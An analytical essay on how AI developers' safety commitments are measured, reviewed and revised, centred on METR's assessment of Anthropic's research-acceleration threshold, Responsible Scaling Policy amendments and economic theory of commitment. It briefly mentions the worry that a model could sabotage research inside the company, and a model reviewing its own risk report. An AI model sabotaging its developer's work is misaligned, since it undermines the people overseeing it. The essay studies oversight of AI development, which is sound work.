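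If the threshold counts only the speed-up that AI produces, as Rodriguez's description suggests, somebody also has to separate that speed-up from everything else. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of 1.72 from AI. On that reading, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast before AI alone had doubled it. METR calls its 80% very uncertain, and splitting a speed-up into shares is crude because the causes probably reinforce each other, so this stricter definition would make it harder to calculate whether the threshold has been met.

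Because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof, even if everyone accepts the test scores. If Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold, as its 2025 policy required for other dangers, it would have failed, because the interval extends to 2.8. Critics who had to show that it was above would also have failed, because the interval starts at 1.5. If the best estimate of 1.9 decides, Anthropic was below the threshold.

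A number is therefore a rule only if the drafter also fixes how to measure it. A speed limit works because everybody already agrees on how to measure miles and hours, but there is no agreed way to measure a year of AI progress. Anthropic would have had to name the index, the models to include, the baseline years, how to treat other causes, and what to do when the interval straddles the threshold. This would have sacrificed some accuracy, because its index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and a procedure fixed in 2026 might have saturated or missed the kind of progress that matters by 2028.

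### Evidence that only METR could see

METR's assessment met some of the conditions for a good check unusually well. METR had what it called an unprecedented amount of evidence, and it published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed a few weeks before selling its shares. But the public saw little of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic did allow METR to publish its main conclusions and to describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

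Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rival developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. This is a good argument, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the redaction was needed for safety.

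In the contract theorists' terms, Anthropic's pace of research became verifiable only to METR. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Publishing everything would have helped, but people outside the company would still have disagreed about what the evidence showed.

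The redactions also skewed the public argument. Ord's objection concerns the benchmark scores, which METR could publish. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Rodriguez cites, replied that the scores were the only part of the analysis that escaped redaction, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Critics could examine what was published, and METR could truthfully answer that other evidence had persuaded it. Some outside checking was still possible. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to test whether Anthropic had sped up or only caught up with its rivals. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

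METR is only partly independent of AI developers. According to KSL, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It was also there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic had more control over some of METR's other work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review of a different part of the August report or cut any of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the terms would have let the company suppress a harsher review. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and expect better access in future.

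Another review was even less independent. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An AI model may well catch an inconsistent argument in a long document, but it can hardly be an independent judge of whether models like itself are safe.

Anthropic publicly filed for its stock market listing on 26 October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and amended the filing in November. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing, the company says it has crossed its threshold, both because of how fast it is moving and because of what it expects from its next models. It had not decided how to respond and was evaluating the implications.

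Anthropic's assessment moved from "less than a factor of 2" to crossed in about three months. Its research may have sped up over the autumn, or METR's findings may have made the earlier assessment hard to defend. Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company a reason for candour that a safety report does not. Outsiders can't yet tell which of these explains the change. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. That analysis will be most useful if Anthropic explains which procedure it used and whether the same procedure would have found the threshold crossed in August.

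### Asking the staff

One way to find out whether AI is speeding up research is to ask the researchers. Anthropic relied on this method in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. A large part of the problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the number of people surveyed, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

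Sample size limits what even a unanimous survey can show. If ten randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a task, up to 26% of the whole staff might still think it can, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a hundred employees, the figure is 3%. The miscounted answer would make little difference to these figures, but a reader who sees only a company's summary couldn't catch such an error.

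A larger survey would still measure opinion. METR had reason to be wary of that, because it had once run an experiment comparing developers' beliefs with their actual performance. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the 19% figure doesn't apply to Claude today, but the gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured times is a reason to distrust belief on its own.

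The wording of the question also changes the answer. In METR's spring survey (2026), AI users reported a median 3x change in the speed of their work, but only a 1.4x to 2x change in its value. METR thinks speed will usually overstate value. For example, a person may write ten scripts in a morning but need only two of them.

By October, informal Slack polls suggested that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because one person's productivity differs from the pace of a company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast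 may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Quantitative data need interpretation as well. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He had to assume that each line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his modelling and his conclusion, though they had the same public figure.

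### Nursing homes in Australia and America

In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), a comparison of nursing home inspection in Australia and the United States, John and Valerie Braithwaite found that different inspectors rated the same homes more consistently under Australia's broad standards than under America's specific rules, contrary to what the discussion so far suggests. Australian inspectors applied 31 standards, on matters such as whether a home felt homelike and whether staff respected residents' privacy and dignity. American inspectors applied hundreds of far more specific rules.

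Their explanation begins with the number of rules. No inspector can check hundreds of requirements in one visit, so each checks some and neglects the rest, and different inspectors favour different rules. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a home is breaking 25 of 500 rules, and two inspectors each have time to check 100 rules chosen at random. Each will find about five breaches, but on average only one breach will appear in both reports. The reports will seem to describe different homes, even though every rule was precise and neither inspector misread one. If there are only 31 standards, both inspectors can consider all of them.

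Australian inspectors also worked in teams, discussed what they saw with each other, the staff and the residents, and came to share an idea of what made a home homelike. Practice seems to have made the vague word "homelike" transparent in Diver's sense. The comparison is between two countries, not two randomly assigned groups of homes, and Australian and American inspection differed in more than the number of rules. Still, it shows that vague words need not produce inconsistent verdicts.

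Something similar happened in METR's reviews of Anthropic. In February and again in August, the company and METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, and the trouble came over a numerical threshold. This supports the Braithwaites less than it seems to, because most informed people would probably have called the risk from those models low. Two reviewers who each clear nine models in ten will likewise often agree by chance. METR also reached the February conclusion by a different route, relying partly on its own later tests of the model. Two judges who reach the same answer under a broad standard for different reasons may disagree about a model that is close to the line.

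The conditions that made the Australian standards work are mostly missing in AI. An inspector can walk into a nursing home, smell the corridor and talk to a resident whose account the owner doesn't control. METR saw a great deal of information at Anthropic, but depended on the company to produce it. There are thousands of nursing homes and they change slowly, so inspectors see the same kinds of failure repeatedly and can learn from one another's verdicts. Reviewers have judged only a handful of frontier models, each unlike the last, and METR's understanding of some possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research changed several times during one assessment. Kwa and his colleagues had worked together for some time and still disagreed over one figure.

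Some of this would improve with practice. If several teams reviewed every risk report and then compared their reasoning, as the Australian inspectors did, they might in time come to mean the same thing by "low risk" or "significantly help". The wording of the standards doesn't prevent this. Anthropic could start by showing the unredacted file it has already assembled for METR, under the same confidentiality, to a second team that hasn't discussed it with METR. If that team also arrived at a figure near two, outsiders would have more than METR's word to rely on, and rivals still wouldn't learn how the speed-up works.

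## How the wording shapes the revision

Since at least May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research has been two years of progress in one, but the company has changed what counts as a year of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, which the company estimated as a 35-fold rise in effective compute per year, so two years of progress meant a rise of about a thousandfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

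The new baseline is higher, so doubling it takes more progress. If an index of AI capability rose by 10 points in an average year and 13 in a year of its fastest stretch, the doubling threshold would go from 20 points a year to 26. Anthropic published the change, so anyone can compare the two texts. But a company can also change what a commitment requires without editing the text, and the wording strongly affects which kind of change happens.

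### Four kinds of change

An amendment changes the text, while a reinterpretation changes only how the company applies it. A company uses an exception when it departs from a commitment under conditions the text sets in advance, in what lawyers call an escape clause. In quiet non-application, the company doesn't do what the text requires and tells nobody at the time.

| Kind of change | What an outsider can notice | Case at Anthropic |
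|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The old and new versions, side by side | The testing interval went from three months to six in 2024 |
| Reinterpretation | Usually nothing, unless the company explains itself | Staff replaced the placeholder tasks in 2024 without an amendment |
| Use of an exception | An announcement, if the clause requires one | None; Anthropic never used its 2025 clause on rivals |
| Quiet non-application | Nothing, until somebody discloses it | Some tests in 2024 fell short of the policy's requirements |

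Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. In its published review of the first year under the policy, the company reported that staff had not designed their tests in one area to show that margin, because their methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's skills, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these gaps added minimal risk. It could recognise the missing margin as a shortfall because the policy gave a number. The October 2024 version asked for "informal estimates" instead, and it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to make one.

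Version 2.2 had a procedure for interpreting "unintentionally ambiguous" text. Anthropic would follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the wording in the next update, which would turn the reinterpretation into an amendment that outsiders could read. The procedure did not require Anthropic to write down how it read "significantly help", because that phrase is deliberately vague. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the officer still makes judgement calls on interpretation, but the policy no longer includes the aim of clarifying the text afterwards.

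### Two clauses and the same new fact

Suppose one company promises not to release any model without strict safeguards if it scores above 60 on the company's laboratory test. Another makes the same promise for any model that could significantly help novices make a biological weapon. Each has a new model that scores 68. Both companies then discover that many of the questions and answers had leaked into the training data, and on fresh questions the models score 52.

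The company with the rule has to decide how to handle the score of 68. It could switch on the safeguards anyway, amend the rule to require fresh questions, or decide that "laboratory test" had always meant a test the model had not seen. It could also use an exception for faulty tests, if the drafter provided one, or release the model and hope that nobody asks. The company with the standard concludes that a score of 52 is no sign of significant help, and releases the model without changing the standard's wording. It may not think of this as a change, since the standard always called for the best available evidence.

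Now suppose instead that the models score 52, but a trial shows that novices who use them complete laboratory tasks twice as often as novices who don't, because the models spot mistakes in photographs of the novices' work. The rule permits release, so a careful company would have to amend the rule to stop itself from releasing them. The standard already forbids release if the company judges the trial honestly.

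A drafter who writes a rule can therefore expect amendments, exceptions and breaches that people can identify. Standards are mostly reinterpreted instead. They seldom need exceptions, because whoever applies them can take special circumstances into account. It is also hard to tell whether a company has read a standard generously or failed to apply it. The company with the standard would plainly breach it by doing no testing, but if it did a little testing and called the result reassuring, few outsiders could tell which had happened.

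### Whether standards protect trust

One argument for standards is that they let companies adapt to new facts without breaking their word. New facts are certain to emerge, and a company with rules must amend its rules in response. Each amendment makes the earlier promise look less reliable. A company with a standard can apply it to the same facts without amending it, and so keeps more of the public's trust.

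Anthropic's record seems at first to contradict the claim that standards need fewer amendments. Version 3.0 replaced many specific requirements with general ones, and amendments then came much faster. The company published four new versions in the 889 days up to and including 3.0, about one every seven months, and another four in the next 134 days, about one every five weeks.

| Version | Took effect | Main changes | Effect on what Anthropic must do |
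|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer testing interval, no tests fixed in advance, a new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next safety level early | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders fall outside the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Conditional pledges to delay; risk reports and safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
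| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | About the same |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | An outside body may demand external review | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New baseline for AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports; the company must disclose redactions | Mixed |

Comparing individual clauses supports the argument better. The recommendations that developers "make a strong argument" for safety are nearly identical in versions 3.0 and 3.4. The phrase "significantly help", used for ordinary biological weapons, has been in place since before 2025. But Anthropic revised the numerical threshold for AI research in April and again in July, and it admitted in the second revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

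One standard did need rewriting, though. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Three months later, Anthropic changed the threshold so that the model must be able to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing the specialist might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. Anthropic recorded only that the revision was meant to track the threat better.

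Some clauses may also appear durable partly because they haven't been used. Nobody has to amend a clause that has never affected a decision, and the recommendations on strong arguments don't bind Anthropic. The threshold for AI research was about to matter, so staff tried to apply it and found cases it didn't settle. For example, it was unclear whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count as crossing it. Under a looser clause, Anthropic could have made the same decision without telling anyone.

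The other premise, that each amendment reduces trust, depends on the direction of the change. In version 3.2, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy, demand an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This seems unlikely to make anyone trust the company less. A company might also gain trust by loosening a rule openly. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, it admitted the missed deadline and gave its reasons. A reader could disagree and still trust the next report more.

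Hidden changes can also reduce trust, but later. Say a company loses one unit of trust when it amends a commitment openly. When it quietly changes its reading of the commitment, it loses nothing unless outsiders discover the change, in which case it loses ten, because they start to doubt its other judgements as well. If the chance of discovery is below 10%, the quiet change loses less trust on average, so a company concerned only with its reputation would choose the standard. But when nobody discovers the change, the company keeps trust that people would withdraw if they knew. The argument for standards therefore shows how a company can look reliable, which is of little use to people trying to find out whether it is.

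Readers can miss an amendment if the change log doesn't record it clearly. The spokesperson who called the promise to define ASL-4 in advance outdated pointed to the October 2024 revision, but the promise doesn't appear in the log entry for that revision. Anthropic announced that it would no longer keep the promise nearly six months later, in the March 2025 entry. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers the reader to a separate explanation. Anthropic links a marked-up comparison with the previous text for version 2.2 and for each of the smaller updates between April and May 2026, but not for 3.0, where readers would need one most.

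### A footnote in May 2025

Version 2.2 contains the smallest of these amendments and one of the most awkward. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of these attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and "internal employees".

A footnote greatly narrowed the phrase "internal employees." The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as any insider who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised strong controls against employees with no such access. The standard therefore left out the employees best placed to steal the weights, although a reader who skipped the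 footnote would have thought it covered all employees.

The change, which Anthropic described as a "minor revision", took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and had to meet the newly narrowed standard.

The company's reasons are respectable. The danger behind the biological threshold was that large numbers of people would get hold of a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any question, was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. For its lower AI research threshold, the company worried that the model itself would sabotage work inside the company, which has little to do with stolen weights.

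But these reasons already applied when Anthropic adopted the earlier wording in October 2024, so it did not amend the rule in May 2025 because the rule had become outdated. Either the company had drafted the original badly and noticed when it had to apply it, or it could not meet the original in time. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has advised it on the policy, has since said that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. This favours the second explanation, although he also described confusion inside the company about what the standard required.

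The wording determined how much of this the public saw. If the policy had promised only to protect the weights against most attackers, Anthropic could have concluded that a handful of trusted employees were not "most attackers" and left the policy unamended. Because the policy listed the attackers, Anthropic had to change the list in public at an embarrassing moment. That change was one of the more useful facts available for judging how well Anthropic was guarding Claude Opus 4, though anyone who thinks amendments destroy trust would count it as a disadvantage of the list.

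### The pledge to pause

Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not secure a model well enough, it would pause the training of comparable or stronger ones.

The same document contained an escape clause, again in a footnote. If another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

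Anthropic never used the clause. Instead, it rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps some duties to delay that apply to a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research), but these duties depend on competitors.

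| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
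| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to copy any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it could do so at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay in the meantime. The last row of the table covers the situation that most worries people about competition between AI companies. Since April 2026, the policy has said that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has no duty to.

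Some conditions of the old escape clause remain in the new text. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals impose similar risks, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. These requirements govern how the company explains a decision to continue, but the old text began with a duty to stop.

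The appendix has mattered more since November, when Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its AI research threshold. By its own definition, Anthropic now has a highly capable model, so it must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It is unlikely to find such evidence because OpenAI is close behind or level. Anthropic can therefore continue without violating the appendix, even if it can't make the strong argument for safety that it recommends to everyone else.

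### Why Anthropic dropped it

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

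The political climate was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. But governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also thought it could not meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, whose highest security level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to make compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

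Outdated thresholds explain only part of the rewrite. The quick biology tests had saturated, which is a good reason to stop relying on them. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported trouble with its lower AI research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 replaces that threshold with the question of whether models have the opportunity to carry out serious sabotage.

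If tests no longer work, a company has a reason to replace them, but that doesn't explain why it would drop the duty to pause, which would apply equally to the new tests. The threshold behind the biology tests was a standard, and Anthropic kept it.

Ambiguous evidence alone can't explain the change either, because Anthropic faced the same ambiguity over Claude Opus 4 and responded by adding safeguards, as the policy required. Meeting ASL-3 was demanding but feasible. At the next levels, the same uncertainty might have meant stopping development for a long time while rivals continued. If rivals had also been required to stop, Anthropic could have tolerated much more ambiguity.

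Competition is therefore the best explanation for the largest change. The new policy says the change was "driven by a collective action problem", though it adds that the problem had not yet arisen. Anthropic revised the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. More precise thresholds might have forced that choice sooner by making it clearer when the company had to stop, but they would not have reduced the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone.

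### Karnofsky's defence and Mowshowitz's reply

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and later led the drafting of version 3.0 after pressing for it for about a year. He considers it an improvement and says its main purpose was to correct design flaws. He thinks a specific commitment is valuable only if the drafter has foreseen the situation well enough. Otherwise, the company may have to do something that is bad for safety, or give up a great deal for a small reduction in risk. He now thinks good commitments are harder to write than he used to believe.

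He also thinks severe consequences distort judgement. If a company must halt development when a model crosses a threshold, its assessors feel pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't believe Anthropic reached unreasonable conclusions. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The policy got many departments to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks because staff could see a way to succeed. The next level of security seemed so far out of reach that it created no comparable urgency.

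The point about pressure is the strongest of these, but it supports other remedies besides flexible goals. Pressure does harm by distorting judgement, so a company could instead use a threshold that leaves less to judge, or have someone outside the company decide. Making the consequences milder is the easiest remedy for the company. It may still be the right one if nobody can write a good threshold and no capable outsider is available, which was roughly Anthropic's situation in February 2026.

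Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He thinks announcing the change was much better than quietly breaking the policy later, and he does not say that Anthropic should have kept the old policy simply because it had promised to. He also thinks Anthropic had already been deciding mostly by its own sense of what arguments were reasonable. But he holds that a company must face consequences for breaking its word, even when breaking it is right. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it.

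Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company always called its policy a living document and reserved the right to change it. Mowshowitz replies that the old text presented continuing despite the danger as an emergency measure, and a comparison of the texts supports him. Version 2.2 stated the duty to hold back in its opening sentence and put the exception in a footnote. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to hold back only in listed circumstances. A reader of version 2.2 could reasonably have expected the company to stop in cases where version 3.0 lets it continue.

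In a second thezvi article, subtitled *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz examines the new text. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one, so he expects that it could always satisfy itself if a release mattered enough. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause. A company that expects to stop training under certain conditions has to plan for it, and in version 2.2 Anthropic had said it would prepare staff for pauses and run exercises. Without the commitment, it may not be ready even if its leaders decide a pause would be wise.

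Karnofsky would like people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That is a sensible way to judge one clause, but part of a commitment's value comes from other people acting on it before they know how things will turn out. A legislator may decide that a voluntary policy makes a statute less urgent, and a researcher may take a job because of the policy. They lose something even when the company changes course for good reasons, and they have more to lose from a specific promise, since a vague one gives them less to plan around. Drafters who want the influence of a specific promise can't expect to revise it as easily as a statement of intent.

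### What OpenAI and Anthropic removed

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it announced the change, so critics could object to it at once. The same revision added a clause on what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a dangerous model. The framework's wording on safeguards, "sufficiently minimized", lets OpenAI change what it demands of each new model without amending the text.

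Anthropic's version 3.0 also left out cyber operations. Version 2.2 had set no threshold for that category, but it had listed it as a capability that needed continuing assessment and promised to test for it. Mowshowitz noticed the omission, pointed out that cyber operations were a core test for both OpenAI and Google, and guessed that Anthropic's models might have passed every test. Anthropic's public explanation of the rewrite did not mention the omission. In one sense this was an amendment, since both texts are public, but readers had to compare two long documents with different structures to find it.

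Before OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra, it had said that its framework no longer fitted its systems. That statement was much clearer than any claim of obsolescence Anthropic made for version 3.0. But OpenAI's old cybersecurity threshold was still in force, so OpenAI had to apply it. If Anthropic had built the same model, its policy would have had no cybersecurity threshold to apply.

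## When outsiders can trust a revision

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, outsiders could suspect that the framework had gone out of date, that it had become inconvenient just as Astra approached its highest threshold, or both. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, because central banks also make promises, know things the public cannot check, and sometimes have good reasons to change course.

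### Promises that look worse when they fall due

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this, so they ignore the announcement, and the government ends up paying for the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best when the government made it is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

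The government in Kydland and Prescott's model is well informed, wants what its citizens want, and always picks the best option still open to it, but it still faces time inconsistency. A developer with perfectly impartial executives would face it too, so the problem is separate from the biased judgement of executives who want to launch a product.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company promises to pause if one of its models crosses a threshold. If people believe the promise, it is worth 50 to the company, because good staff join, customers trust it and legislators hold off regulating. There is a one in four chance that a model will cross the threshold, and a pause would then cost 80, so the expected cost of keeping the promise is 20 and the company gains 30 on average. But by the time a model crosses the threshold, the company already has the 50. Pausing would cost it 80, while breaking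 the promise would cost perhaps 30 in lost reputation, so it breaks the promise. Outsiders who can work this out will discount the promise from the start.

People would believe the promise if breaking it cost the company more than 80. Pausing costs more as rivals catch up, so a promise that was believable when the company had a comfortable lead may not be later.

### Putting a price on the exit

An unbreakable promise is believable, but it leaves the company stuck with any threshold that goes out of date. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a compromise. A government hands control of inflation to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Lohmann finds that the best penalty is greater than zero but finite. In normal times the banker acts freely. In a severe economic shock, the banker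 gives way just enough to keep the government from accepting the penalty, so the government never overrules the banker.

In the invented example, pausing under a sound threshold costs the company 80. Suppose that pausing under an outdated one costs 200, because every new model crosses it and the company has to pause repeatedly. If revising the promise costs 30, the company will revise it in both cases. If revising costs 250, the company will never revise it. If revising costs 120, the company will revise the promise only when the threshold is outdated, which is what outsiders want.

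Charging a company for revising a promise works only if outdated promises cost more to keep than sound ones. For AI the reverse could be true, since the most expensive pause might be on a model that is both very dangerous and far ahead of its rivals. If that pause cost 1,000, a price of 120 would not deter the company from revising its promise. A price is most useful for deterring revisions that a company makes for a small advantage, and somebody still needs to examine the reasons for the others.

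*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, by Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe (2005), considers a central bank that has private information about the economy. Some freedom lets the bank act on that information, but a bank that wants more inflation can always claim that its information calls for it, and nobody can check. Under the paper's assumptions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank may do as it likes. The cap should be tighter when the temptation to inflate is strong relative to the value of the information, and in the extreme case the bank should have no freedom.

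Frontier developers have a great deal of private information and a strong temptation to loosen their safeguards, so the theory supports giving them limited discretion. It also suggests limiting them only in the direction of the temptation. A central bank is tempted to allow too much inflation, so its limit is a cap. A developer can similarly be left free to tighten its safeguards, and outsiders risk little by trusting a tighter commitment.

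### How much a revision tells an outsider

Loosening is harder to interpret. Imagine 100 thresholds, of which 30 are out of date and 70 still work. (These figures are also invented.) The developer revises all 30 outdated thresholds and, because it is tempted, 35 of the others. Outsiders see 65 revisions, of which 30, or 46%, are warranted. Seeing a revision therefore raises their estimate of the chance that a given threshold was out of date from 30% to 46%, but it is still slightly more likely than not that the threshold was fine.

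Now suppose a reviewer has to approve each revision, and passes 90% of the warranted ones and 20% of the unwarranted ones. That leaves 27 warranted and 7 unwarranted revisions, so 79% of the revisions outsiders see are warranted. However, three outdated thresholds stay in force because the reviewer wrongly rejected their revision.

These results depend heavily on how many thresholds were out of date to begin with. The table varies that number and keeps everything else the same.

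| Share of thresholds out of date | Revisions that are warranted, without a reviewer | Revisions that are warranted, with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 79% |
| 60% | 75% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% |

Some disagreements about revisions are about which row applies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn from. He thought it might be more useful for critics to look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions, than to complain about a lack of rigour. If nearly all early thresholds contain some error, the bottom row applies, where a revision is usually warranted and a reviewer adds little.

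But an out-of-date threshold can be too tight or too loose, so a high rate of error is a good reason to revise often but a much weaker reason to trust any particular loosening. Suppose that 80 of the 100 thresholds are out of date, 40 in each direction. The developer rightly loosens the 40 that are too tight, but also gives in to temptation and loosens half of the other 60. Only 40 of its 70 changes, or 57%, were warranted.

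### What makes a revision informative

The reviewer is useful because she passes warranted revisions four and a half times as often as unwarranted ones. Outsiders can judge anything else that accompanies a revision the same way, by asking how much more often a company would do it if the revision were warranted than if it were not. A positive blog post is not evidence that a revision is warranted, because every company writes one either way.

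A revision is more believable when it follows criteria the company published beforehand, because the company chose them before it knew which answer would suit it. For example, a company might replace a test after three successive models score above 95, as it said two years ago that it would.

A reviewer's consent is only as reliable as her judgement. If the hypothetical reviewer approved half of the unwarranted revisions instead of a fifth, the share of approved revisions that were warranted would fall from 79% to 61%. If she approved 90% of both warranted and unwarranted revisions, it would fall to 46%, the same as with no reviewer. Outsiders cannot tell these reviewers apart unless they see some of the refusals.

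Published reasons help if a false reason is likely to be caught, so they should include facts that others can check, such as the scores on a test that has supposedly saturated. They should also address every part of the dropped promise. After *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was published, Anthropic replied that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But its 2023 promise had also covered the evaluations that would warn of ASL-4, and the policy did not include them.

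Advance notice matters mainly because it makes self-serving revisions less tempting. A company may gain a great deal by loosening a threshold a week before a launch, but it gains little by doing so a year before any model comes near the threshold. Notice also gives critics time to find mistakes before anyone relies on the new text.

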